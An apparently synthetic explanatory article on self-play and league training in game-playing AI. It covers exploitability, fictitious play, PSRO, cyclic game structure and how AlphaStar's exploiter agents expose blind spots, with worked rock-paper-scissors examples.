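# League training, exploiter agents and the blind spots that self-play leaves

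## Self-play, autocurricula and exploitable blind spots

Self-play means training a program for a competitive game by having it play against current or earlier versions of itself. It has produced superhuman programs for Go, chess and Stratego. Such a program can still lose to a weak opponent that steers the game into situations the training hardly covered. League training is one way to address this. Alongside the agent they intend to use, developers train exploiters, which are agents trained to beat particular opponents and thereby expose their weaknesses.

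### Policies, rewards and equilibria

Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. In a game, the reward can be as simple as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which is usually a neural network that takes in the position and gives a probability for each available move. Training shifts those probabilities towards moves that led to reward. Most of the games discussed here are two-player and zero-sum, which means that whatever one player wins, the other loses.

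Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, characterise self-play by an agent's interactions with copies or past versions of itself. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual set-up as two nested loops. The inner loop improves one policy against a pool of opponents, and the outer loop controls which policies enter the pool and how often each one plays. In the simplest form of self-play the pool holds only the current policy, while a league uses an elaborate outer loop.

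The best response to an opponent is the policy that scores highest against it. Exploiters rely on being able to search for this policy with ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that this is possible because an opponent whose policy is frozen becomes part of the environment.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to pick each option a third of the time. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is guaranteed to earn on average at least the value of the game, a fixed amount that is zero for rock-paper-scissors, against any opponent. But it doesn't necessarily exploit bad play. Against someone who always plays rock, the equilibrium policy only ties on average,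 while always playing paper would win every time.

### A learning opponent as a curriculum

In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks, typically ordered from easier to harder, that somebody normally has to design. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues introduced the word "autocurriculum" in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019). They define it as "a self-generated sequence of challenges" that arises when several learners adapt to one another. The definition covers evolving species and human societies as well as artificial agents.

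They illustrate the idea with a solitary version of Go, in which one player puts black stones on a 19 × 19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and after finding it the player has nothing left to learn. The task becomes Go when a second player answers each black stone with a white one.

Suppose player one learns a good reply to player two's current strategy. Player two then changes strategy, which changes player one's best response, so player one faces a new task under the same rules. Once player one has learned the new reply, player two has a reason to change again. Leibo and colleagues call this effect "exploration by exploitation". An agent that always follows what it currently takes to be the best policy still meets new situations because its opponent keeps changing strategy.

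In self-play, an agent faces opponents of about its own skill, so the difficulty rises as it improves. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues called this a "natural curriculum" in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), two years before the word "autocurriculum" appeared. A copy of the agent can also exploit the agent's errors, so the agent benefits from correcting them.

*Neural MMO* (2019), which introduced a game world for large numbers of agents, describes competition as a "curriculum magnifier", not a curriculum in itself, because a poor environment gives competitors little to discover. The challenges can also repeat in a cycle. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a plain-language account of the company's StarCraft II program, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock is followed by one that favours paper, then one that favours scissors, and later one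 that returns to rock. This cycle is non-transitive, meaning that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each version beats the one before it, but the agent ends where it began. Forgetting makes such cycles more likely, because a network trained only against recent opponents may lose the ability to beat older ones. The common remedy is to keep a varied set of old versions as opponents, and AlphaStar's league also included exploiters.

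### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how much a best-responding opponent can win from a policy beyond the value of the game. Write v(π, σ) for the average payoff of policy π against opponent σ, V for the value of the game to the player using π, and b(π) for the best response to π. Then

exploitability of π = V − v(π, b(π)).

Exploitability is never negative, and an equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. Timbers and colleagues compute exploitability for each player and average the two values. When both players use the same policy in a symmetric game, the average equals either player's value.

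A rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. An opponent who plays the same move every time can choose rock, paper or scissors.

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | +0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

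Constant paper is the best response. Mixing replies cannot improve on it, because a mixture only averages the numbers in the last column. The player's payoff against constant paper is −0.1 and the value of the game is 0, so the exploitability is 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1 per game.

If the same player meets an opponent who always plays rock, it wins 30% of the games with paper and loses 30% with scissors, so the two are even. Yet always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, ten times that of the first player. Two players can therefore be even in a direct match although one could lose much more heavily to a different opponent.

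### Average-case and worst-case strength

Average-case strength is how well a policy does against ordinary opponents, as measured by a rating or a win rate on a public ladder. Worst-case strength, v(π, b(π)) in the notation above, is how well it does against the best attacker.

Most claims of superhuman play rest on average performance. The agent that Straka and colleagues trained for Generals.io, a strategy game of armies on a partly hidden grid, came first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month run on the public ladder and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games there. It also beat the player whom the community regards as the best of all time by 189 games to 67. These results are strong evidence of skill, and the 256 games gave one expert some chance to look for a weakness. But none of the results behind the claim that the agent is superhuman came against an opponent trained specifically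 to beat it. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that AlphaStar's ladder games placed it above 99.8% of ranked human players, but cautions that these conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

Poker shows how much the two measures can differ. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) examined programs from an annual computer competition. These programs approximate an equilibrium of a simplified game and did not learn by self-play with neural networks, but the measurement problem is the same. Matches among the top three programs of 2016 ended with margins below 24 thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand. Lisý and Bowling then attacked the second- and third-placed programs and two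 older entrants. All four lost more than 3,180 thousandths per hand, whereas a player who immediately folds every hand loses 750. The second-placed program, Slumbot, had beaten the third-placed Act1 in the competition but was easier to exploit.

A blind spot is a kind of situation that a policy handles badly and an opponent can bring about. Suppose an agent always loses in one such situation, but ordinary opponents stumble into it only once in 10,000 games. The agent's win rate would drop by at most 0.01 percentage points, which is too small to notice on any ladder. An attacker who can force the situation in 90% of games would win at least that share of them.

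Exploitability, however, can fail to distinguish strong agents from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both have the maximum exploitability, though the first is the better player. They therefore propose also considering how much training an attacker needs. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) include this idea in one of their definitions of robustness, which requires that training a successful attacker take a large amount of computation. Another requires that the agent make no game-losing blunder that a human would avoid.

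### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

Computing an exact best response requires searching the whole game tree. This is barely feasible for limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰. Researchers therefore train or program an attacker and record how much it wins. The best response wins at least as much on average as any legal attacker, so the result is a lower bound on exploitability. A better attacker may always exist. In the rock-paper-scissors example, an attacker that had only discovered constant rock would give an exploitability estimate of zero.

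Lisý and Bowling found this problem in a program that distinguished every possible hand of cards but whose strategy covered only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. Their simple attacker tracked how likely each hidden hand was and chose the bet that looked best if nobody raised again. Restricted to the same four actions, the attacker lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while an exact best response under that restriction won 90. When the attacker could use many other bet sizes in the last two betting rounds, it won 2,403. The program's policy was the same in all three tests, and its blind spot was bets that its strategy did not cover.

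Different attackers can also miss different weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues compared an attacker that learns with the hand-designed poker attacker. Against an opponent that always calls, the learning attacker won 69% of the available winnings and the hand-designed one won 99%. Against an opponent that acts at random, the learning attacker won 99% and the hand-designed one 65%. Testing with only one attacker would have badly underestimated how exploitable one of the opponents was.

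A failed attack is even weaker evidence of robustness. The same group trained attackers against its own version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learns board games by self-play. In chess, the attacker beat a version saved after 50,000 training steps but failed against versions from 100,000 steps onwards. Even the finished program was not a strong player. It beat the chess engine Stockfish at level 5 but not at any higher level. The researchers attributed the failure to the attacker, which never won a game and so had no reward to learn from.

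*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that trained attackers earned about 1.0 per round against an early version of Solly, a self-play agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and progressively less against later versions. Solly may have become less exploitable overall, or only harder for that kind of attacker to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze trained policies for the fighting game Street Fighter, trained an exploiter against each, and used the exploiter's success rate to estimate exploitability. In a separate check, human players beat the agents rather consistently with a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks, so at least one simple weakness had survived the training.

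### The puzzle

Self-play can leave even a superhuman agent with exploitable weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversarial policies, whose only aim is to make one particular victim lose, against the Go program KataGo. These policies won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though they lost to human amateurs. The result is surprising because each version of a self-play agent trains against an equally skilled opponent that gains from its every mistake, and idealised forms of self-play provably reach an equilibrium that nobody can exploit. The paper notes that one would naturally expect self-play to tend to find the easy exploits and make the agent immune to them.

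One plausible explanation is that, in self-play, the network gets no practice in positions that neither copy brings about, however many games it plays. Timbers and colleagues guess that their Go agent misjudged crowded final positions for a similar reason, having probably met them only at the start of training. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing a single opponent with identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration. If they are right, exploiters should help, because an exploiter can gain by steering games into positions that the main agent does not reach on its own.

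Different kinds of evidence test different parts of that explanation. Convergence proofs establish what self-play achieves when every best response is exact, a condition that large games do not meet. Ablations, which remove one component of a system and measure the loss, can isolate what exploiters contribute, although ratings measure only average performance. The strategies that emerge in competitive games show whether opponents keep setting new tasks, but not which situations the agents never visited. A successful deliberate attack proves that a blind spot exists. Attempts at repair are the most direct test of whether training against generated opponents removes blind spots, if a new attacker is trained afterwards, since a defence may work only against the attacks used to develop it. Training attackers and defenders together in language models extends the question to opponents whose moves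 can be any text.

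## What game theory promises for self-play and populations

Every best response in rock-paper-scissors is easy to compute exactly, so the game can show how the simplest form of self-play fails and what a record of past opponents adds.

### Replying to the latest opponent

In rock-paper-scissors, if each new version of an agent is the best response to the version before it, the agent cycles through the three moves for as long as training lasts. Each version wins every game against its predecessor, so testing only against the predecessor would show a perfect score. Yet every version has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible in this game.

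### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951, a player chooses the best reply to an opponent who picks at random from all their past moves. In self-play at rock-paper-scissors, if both copies start with rock and break ties in the same order (rock, then paper, then scissors), they always make the same move, so one record of past moves is enough for both.

After round 1, the record holds one rock, and the best reply is paper. After round 2, it holds one rock and one paper. Against those two entries, paper earns 1 in total, scissors 0 and rock −1, so the agent plays paper again. After round 3, paper and scissors tie at 1 each, and the tie-breaking rule selects paper. After round 4, the record holds one rock and three papers. Scissors earns 2 against it and paper only 1, so the agent plays scissors for the next five rounds.

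| Rounds | Move | Share of rock, paper and scissors so far | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 |
| 2–4 | Paper | 25%, 75%, 0% | 0.50 |
| 5–9 | Scissors | 11%, 33%, 56% | 0.22 |
| 10–16 | Rock | 50%, 19%, 31% | 0.19 |
| 17–25 | Paper | 32%, 48%, 20% | 0.16 |
| 26–36 | Scissors | 22%, 33%, 44% | 0.11 |

After 900 rounds, the record contains 280 rocks, 300 papers and 320 scissors, close to a third each, and the exploitability of the average strategy is 0.022. At the end of each run of scissors, exploitability equals 2/(3√t), where t is the total number of rounds played, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

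The agent keeps cycling through rock, paper and scissors in runs that grow by two rounds each time, and its current move always has an exploitability of 1. Only its average play converges. In neural fictitious self-play, a deep-learning version of fictitious play that Heinrich and Silver published in 2016, a separate network learns to imitate the agent's past play. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), that averaging network "carries the entire guarantee". A developer who deployed the newest best response instead would lose that guarantee.

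### The convergence theorem and its conditions

Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges in every finite two-player zero-sum game. More precisely, the players' average strategies come arbitrarily close to the set of Nash equilibria from any starting point and under any tie-breaking rule (Moon, 2026, *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*). The theorem requires each player to find an exact best response to the opponent's full record in every round. It doesn't extend to all games with more players or non-zero-sum payoffs, and Shapley gave a counterexample in 1963.

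A game can have many equilibria, and Moon proves that in some zero-sum games the average never converges to a single one. This does not increase exploitability, because every equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game has an exploitability of zero.

Slow convergence is a more serious problem. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the distance from equilibrium always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, the rate in the example above. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) refuted this with a game that has ten strategies per player, no ties after the first step, and a rate of only t^(−1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then gave, for every whole number k ≥ 2, a game with (k+1)² − 5 strategies per player and a rate of t^(−1/k). The 2026 paper measures distance by the duality gap, the sum of the two players'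 exploitabilities. For k = 8, each player has 76 strategies, and halving the gap takes about 256 times as many rounds.

These are artificial games built to be slow, and Abernethy and colleagues leave open which properties of a game would ensure Karlin's rate. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025), however, proves that the players' total regret stays bounded in ordinary rock-paper-scissors if ties are broken by following the cycle of which move beats which. Regret is the payoff a player missed by not using the best fixed strategy throughout. The exploitability of the average strategy then falls in proportion to 1/t. Still, the new lower bounds show that no convergence rate given by a fixed power of the number of rounds holds for every zero-sum game, even with perfect best responses.

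### Double oracle and PSRO

Fictitious play gives every past reply equal weight, including replies that have long been useless. The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, calculates the weights instead. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended it from single moves to whole policies and named the result Policy-Space Response Oracles, or PSRO. The method repeats four steps:

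1. Play the policies in the population against one another and enter the average payoffs in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game and compute a mixture over its policies, for example a Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a best response to that mixture. The response may use any strategy in the full game, including strategies that the population lacks.
4. If the response gains something, add it to the population and start again. Otherwise stop.

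In rock-paper-scissors, with exact best responses and a population that contains only rock, the method goes as follows.

| Population | Equilibrium of the table | Best response in the full game | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | All rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | All paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | None does better than tie | 0 |

The final mixture is an equilibrium of the full game because no strategy gains against it. The method also eventually stops in any finite game. No policy already in the population can gain against an equilibrium of the table, so every response that gains is new, and a finite game has only finitely many strategies to add.

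In the worst case, as here, the method has to add every strategy. The table shows that exploitability stays at 1 until the last missing strategy is added and then drops to zero, whereas fictitious play had already halved it by round 4. A population can therefore be one policy short of a complete solution and still be as exploitable as it was at the start.

Changing only the mixture in step 2 turns PSRO into other methods. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives self-play, equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle. Prioritized fictitious self-play, which AlphaStar uses, weights past opponents by how often the agent beats them.

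Lanctot and colleagues noted that a response trained against an equilibrium mixture gets no practice in parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches, which can leave it with blind spots there. As a compromise, they gave every policy in the population at least a small probability of appearing as an opponent. The response then trains in more situations, but only those that some member of the population can bring about.

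PSRO also requires a lot of computation and storage. With n players and K policies each, the payoff table has Kⁿ entries, and training each response from scratch repeats much basic learning. Lanctot and colleagues therefore built a parallel version with a fixed number of levels, whose processes train against slightly outdated copies of one another. It needs much less storage but only approximates PSRO. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove game simulation from the method.

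### Transitive and cyclic parts of a game

Self-play does not always go in circles. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that any symmetric zero-sum game between agents is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. Let φ(v, w) be the payoff to agent v against agent w. In a transitive game every agent has a rating f, and the payoff is the difference between the ratings:

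φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

In a cyclic game, each agent's payoffs average to zero over all opponents, so its wins against some balance its losses to others. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes how to split a game into transitive and cyclic parts. An agent's rating is its average payoff against all agents. The differences between ratings form the transitive part, and the remainder is the cyclic part. The split is unique for a given distribution of agents.

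In an invented example with three strategies, X beats Y by 4 points, Y beats Z by 4, and Z beats X by 1. If each strategy scores 0 against itself, X's average margin is (0 + 4 − 1)/3 = 1, Y's is 0, and Z's is −1.

| Match | Actual margin | Margin from ratings | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | +4 | +1 | +3 |
| Y against Z | +4 | +1 | +3 |
| Z against X | +1 | −2 | +3 |

The remainder is rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 3. Self-play that starts from Z would move to Y and then to X, with the rating rising each time, but the best response to X is Z, which has the lowest rating. In equilibrium, a player uses X and Z four ninths of the time each and Y one ninth. Someone choosing strategies by rating might therefore discard Z, even though it is used as often as X, the highest-rated strategy.

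Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that self-play suits games in which the transitive part dominates. In these games, beating the latest version implies beating all the earlier ones, and an opponent of similar strength gives a better learning signal than a weak one. Where cycles matter, they propose improving a population as a whole. One of their methods trains each useful agent only against opponents it already beats or ties with, so that it builds on its strengths. They argue that training agents against opponents they lose to would reduce variety, because rock trained against paper becomes more like scissors.

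They tested the idea on two games with strong cycles. In Colonel Blotto, two players each divide ten coins among three areas, and whoever puts more coins on an area wins it. Differentiable Lotto is a continuous relative of Blotto. Their method produced the strongest populations in both games, and self-play, represented only by its final agent, did worst. When they kept all of self-play's earlier versions as a population, it slightly outperformed training against equilibrium-weighted or equally weighted opponents in Blotto, but still came last in Lotto. In Blotto, the advantage of those two methods over self-play therefore came from keeping old agents rather than from the choice of training opponents. The experiments compared populations and did not measure how exploitable a single agent was.

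### How much diversity a population needs

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the number of policies a population needs to cover a game's cycles depends on skill. The paper argues that games people play for enjoyment have few ways to play extremely badly, a vast number of mediocre styles that beat one another in cycles, and few ways to play extremely well. Plotted with skill on the vertical axis and the extent of the cycles as the width, such a game resembles a spinning top.

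A game could have several levels of skill, each with its own rock, paper and scissors, where every strategy beats everything on the levels below. A learner that trains against the lowest-level rock may learn the lowest-level paper, which wins without being any more skilled. If the population contains all three strategies from that level, only a policy from a higher level can beat them all.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove a theorem about populations of fixed size. At each step, a new strategy that beats every member replaces one of them. The process reaches the top if the population is at least as large as the widest level. A smaller population suffices if one member is above the widest level, since the levels narrow above it. Training that starts from an imitation of human play may therefore need less diversity.

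*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* draws its evidence from nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II. For the board games, roughly 1,000 agents per game were sampled by varying the depth and random seed of standard search programs, including agents that tried to lose. The payoffs had the predicted shape. In simulated training on these payoffs, small populations cycled, while populations above a critical size reached the strongest strategy in almost all experiments. Artificial games behaved differently. In one purely cyclic game, no population size prevented cycling, and in Blotto the number of strategies a player must mix keeps growing as play gets stronger.

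However, the sampled agents came from general-purpose search, and none had learned to look for a particular opponent's mistakes. This matters in Go, where KataGo beats human amateurs, amateurs beat the adversarial policies that Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained, and those policies beat KataGo. With strict levels, all three would have to be on the same level, so a population around a superhuman program would still need to cover some very weak play.

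Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that real games lack such strict levels, and they give a looser version. The strategies used in an equilibrium form the top group, those used in an equilibrium of the remaining strategies form the next, and so on. A higher group as a whole does at least as well as a lower one, but one of its members may lose to a strategy in a lower group. Progress is then guaranteed only if the population contains an entire group, including any odd specialists in it.

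Nobody can check that requirement in a large game. Finding the size of a level would require searching the entire game tree, and Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their construction, each player encodes an identity number in the order in which it fills its own half of the board. Each then reads the other's number and follows a script for who should win, with the designated loser resigning if necessary. These strategies are absurd and mostly weak, but they rule out covering every cycle by brute force. The spinning top is best read as an explanation of why modest populations often work, since it gives developers no figure for how large a population must be.

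### Learning an equilibrium without a population

Another approach changes the learning rule so that a single policy stops cycling. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues used it to train DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Each player arranges 40 pieces whose types the opponent cannot see, and the game has about 10⁵³⁵ possible states. Training that directly minimised exploitability would require estimating the best response at every stage, which Perolat and colleagues consider intractable for Stratego.

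Their algorithm, Regularised Nash Dynamics, starts from a reference policy and repeats three steps. It first changes the reward, so that a player who chooses action a receives

r(a) − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a)),

where π is the current policy, π_ref the reference policy and η a positive number that sets the strength of the adjustment. Choosing an action more often than the reference policy does now carries a cost. The opponent's deviations count in the player's favour in the same way, so the game remains zero-sum. In the second step, learning raises the probability of actions that earn more than the policy's average. Without the adjustment this process can circle around an equilibrium for ever, but in the modified game it converges to a single point. That point is not yet an equilibrium of the original game. The third step makes it the new reference policy, and the sequence of such points provably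 converges to an equilibrium of the original game.

The proof applies to exact calculations, which DeepNash replaces with neural networks and a fixed number of learning steps per round. It also needed extra filtering to remove bad moves that it had a small chance of playing. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on the Gravon games site, ranking third there, and won more than 97% of its games against earlier programs. These results show expert play on average, but the claim that DeepNash resists exploitation rests on the theory.

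Later programs have surpassed it. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, which combines self-play with search during the game. It beat the most decorated human Stratego player by a large margin, using far less computation and data than earlier efforts. In Generals.io, Straka and colleagues reached superhuman play with an ordinary policy-gradient method and a reward based only on winning or losing. They found that a moving average of the network's parameters consistently played better than the latest parameters. This resembles the averaging in fictitious play, but averaging parameters is different from mixing strategies, so Robinson's theorem does not apply. Strong average play evidently requires neither a league nor a convergence proof, so it is poor evidence that either has removed the blind spots.

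### Where the guarantees fail

In practice, PSRO uses reinforcement learning, which only approximates the best responses. A learned response's gain against the current mixture is therefore only a lower bound on the mixture's exploitability, as with any trained attacker. PSRO stops when training finds no response that gains anything, and this can happen either because the mixture is an equilibrium or because the learner has failed. Lanctot and colleagues point out that fictitious play can handle approximate responses, and a small error in each one need not matter much. If the learner misses the same winning strategy in every round, however, the error is much larger, and more rounds do not reduce it.

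Populations are also tiny compared with the number of strategies in a game. Czarnecki and colleagues count more than 10⁵⁶⁷ behaviourally distinct pure strategies even in tic-tac-toe, so the guarantee that double oracle stops after finitely many additions has little practical value. A population of fixed size must discard some of its members, and a member that looks useless may be the only one that can beat a future opponent.

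Training with limited exploration can miss such an opponent completely. An example is rock-paper-scissors with two added strategies. The hidden strategy, H, beats rock, paper and scissors. Its counter, C, beats H but loses to everything else. The table shows the row player's payoff.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | H | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
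| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| H | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A learner that never discovers H will settle on playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. Against this mixture, each of those three moves averages 0 and C loses every time. The measured exploitability is 0, so PSRO stops. But H wins every game against the mixture, so the true exploitability is 1, the same as for always playing rock.

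H may be hard to find even if it is easy to play. Suppose it consists of five unusual actions in a row, and the learner tries each one 1% of the time at the point where it is needed. The full sequence then comes up once in 10 billion games on average. If partial sequences earn no reward, nothing guides the learner towards the full one, and it has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a billion games.

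Missing a strategy also distorts the apparent value of the others. In the full game, the equilibrium plays H and C a third of the time each, and rock, paper and scissors a ninth each. Before anyone finds H, however, C loses to every other known strategy and looks worthless. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that appears dominated may belong to a cycle that is only partly present in the population. Their measure of diversity counts only agents played in the population's equilibrium, so C would not count. A measure that rewarded unfamiliar behaviour regardless of results might keep C, along with many strategies that really are worthless.

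Balduzzi and colleagues suggest that training against random mixtures of opponents would eventually reveal the missing parts of a game. In this example that would take a long time, because H earns the same reward against every mixture of rock, paper and scissors, and no such mixture makes the five-action sequence more likely. An exploiter that explores the same way as the main agent would probably also find no gain. To help, it needs to search differently, for example from another starting policy or with a reward for unusual play.

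Once any learner finds H, the repair is quick. H joins the population and takes all the weight in the table's equilibrium. The best response is then C, and once C is added, no response gains anything. If the game had several hidden strategies, each with its own counter, adding C would fix only one weakness.

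## How AlphaStar's league works and what its ablations show

Vinyals and colleagues introduced league training in 2019 with AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II. AlphaStar's exploiters faced different opponents from the main agents and were often restarted, so they searched for strategies somewhat differently. But every agent in the league started from the same policy, trained to imitate human play, which may have limited what the exploiters could find.

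### StarCraft II and the human starting point

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy all the opponent's buildings. Players choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and call for different strategies. They can see opposing units only within sight of their own. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, and AlphaStar has roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

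An agent rarely discovers a new strategy in such a game by trial and error alone. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. To benefit from air units, it would have to put up the right buildings in the right order and then fly the aircraft skilfully, over thousands of steps. Clumsy attempts lose more games than ground fighting does, so ordinary reinforcement learning discourages them.

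The researchers first trained a network to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded human games, all by players in the top 22%, and then refined it on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. The resulting policy ranked above 84% of human players on average, and every agent in the league began as a copy of it. During reinforcement learning, agents were penalized when their action probabilities departed from those of this policy. In some games, a main agent also received a build order (the first 20 units and buildings) from a human game and earned extra reward for following it.

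### Three kinds of agent

Twelve agents learned in parallel for 44 days, each using 32 of Google's specialised chips. Each of the three races had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, so three quarters of the hardware went to exploiters, which were not intended for final use. All twelve agents regularly added frozen copies of themselves, called players, to the league, which had almost 900 players by the end.

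| | Main agents (3) | Main exploiters (3) | League exploiters (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 35% self-play; 50% PFSP against all past players; 15% PFSP against forgotten opponents and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or their past copies if the current ones are too strong | PFSP against all past players |
| Copied into the league | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
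| Reset to the imitation policy | Never | After every copy | With a 25% chance after each copy |

At the training speed that Vinyals and colleagues report, about 50,000 steps a second, 2 billion steps takes 11 hours.

The main agents are meant to beat every opponent. They play 35% of their games in self-play against the current main agents of all three races, which keeps the opposition at about their own level. Half their games are against the league's past players, with more games against those they find difficult. The remaining 15% guard against losing to an old main agent that the agent used to beat, and against losing to a past main exploiter. If neither problem exists, these games become self-play too. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an independent open-source version of the league's rules, checks first for past main exploiters that the main agent beats less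 than 30% of the time, and then for past copies of the main agent that it has forgotten how to beat.

Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents. A newly reset exploiter is much weaker than a main agent late in training and may lose every game, leaving it with no reward to learn from. When its chance of winning is below 20%, it therefore plays half its games against older copies of the main agents, facing those near its own level more often.

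League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. Main exploiters do not train against them, so league exploiters have less need to cover their own weaknesses. After saving a copy of itself, a league exploiter has a 75% chance of continuing from where it was, which gives it longer to develop a strategy than a main exploiter gets.

Suppose the Protoss main agent has stopped defending against very early attacks. A main exploiter starts from the imitation policy, which includes some early attacks learned from human games, and reinforcement learning strengthens the ones that win. Once the exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, the league saves a frozen copy and resets the exploiter. The central matchmaking program records how often each agent beats each player, and it schedules more games between the main agent and the new copy because the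 main agent loses to it. As the main agent learns to defend, it plays that copy less often. Meanwhile, the reset exploiter has already started searching for another weakness.

This procedure repeats the attack after each repair, which is a harder test than training against a fixed list of known attacks. It still depends on the exploiter finding the next weakness within its 4 billion steps.

### Why an exploiter can be fragile

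An exploiter can be useful without being a good player. In October 2019, DeepMind compared it to a friend who helps a StarCraft player practise by playing one particular strategy. The friend is useful if the strategy exposes a flaw in the player's game, even if it would lose to most other people.

An exploiter that puts all its resources into one early attack has no economy to fall back on, so any opponent who survives the attack will probably win. If the exploiter also had to beat opponents who defend well, it would need to train partly for the later game and might abandon the early attack. Resetting it serves a similar purpose. An agent that has spent weeks improving one strategy is unlikely to try another, but a fresh copy of the imitation policy may develop in a different direction.

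Vinyals and colleagues counted the rock-paper-scissors cycles among the league's Protoss players in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games. About 3,000,000 cycles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Part of this gap comes from the number of exploiters. If main agents made up a quarter of the players, trios with an exploiter would outnumber trios without one by about 63 to 1. But cycles with an exploiter outnumbered cycles without one by about 15,000 to 1, so exploiters were much more prone to cycles than main agents.

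Newer main agents consistently beat older main agents and exploiters, so the exploiters could cycle through strategies without making the main agents cycle too.

### How PFSP chooses opponents

The equal shares of fictitious self-play waste many games on opponents that the agent almost always beats. PFSP makes the share depend on x, the agent's estimated chance of winning. The probability that agent A plays opponent B from a set of candidates C is

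P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C),

where the sum runs over all the candidates. The function f sets the priority. Vinyals and colleagues use two versions:

- f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ favours the hardest opponents, and more strongly so for larger p. This is the default.
- f(x) = x(1 − x) favours opponents that the agent beats about half the time. Main exploiters use this version, as do main agents that are struggling.

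The *Nature* article gives no value for p, but DI-engine uses 2. The table shows the effect for an agent whose chances of beating three opponents are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. With p = 2, the priorities are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. They add up to 0.90, so the hardest opponent gets 0.64/0.90, or 71%, of the games.

| Agent's chance of winning | Equal shares | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
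| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The default suits a main agent, which has to remove its worst weaknesses. An exploiter that has just been reset gets opponents closer to its own level, because it might win almost no games against the hardest ones and so learn little.

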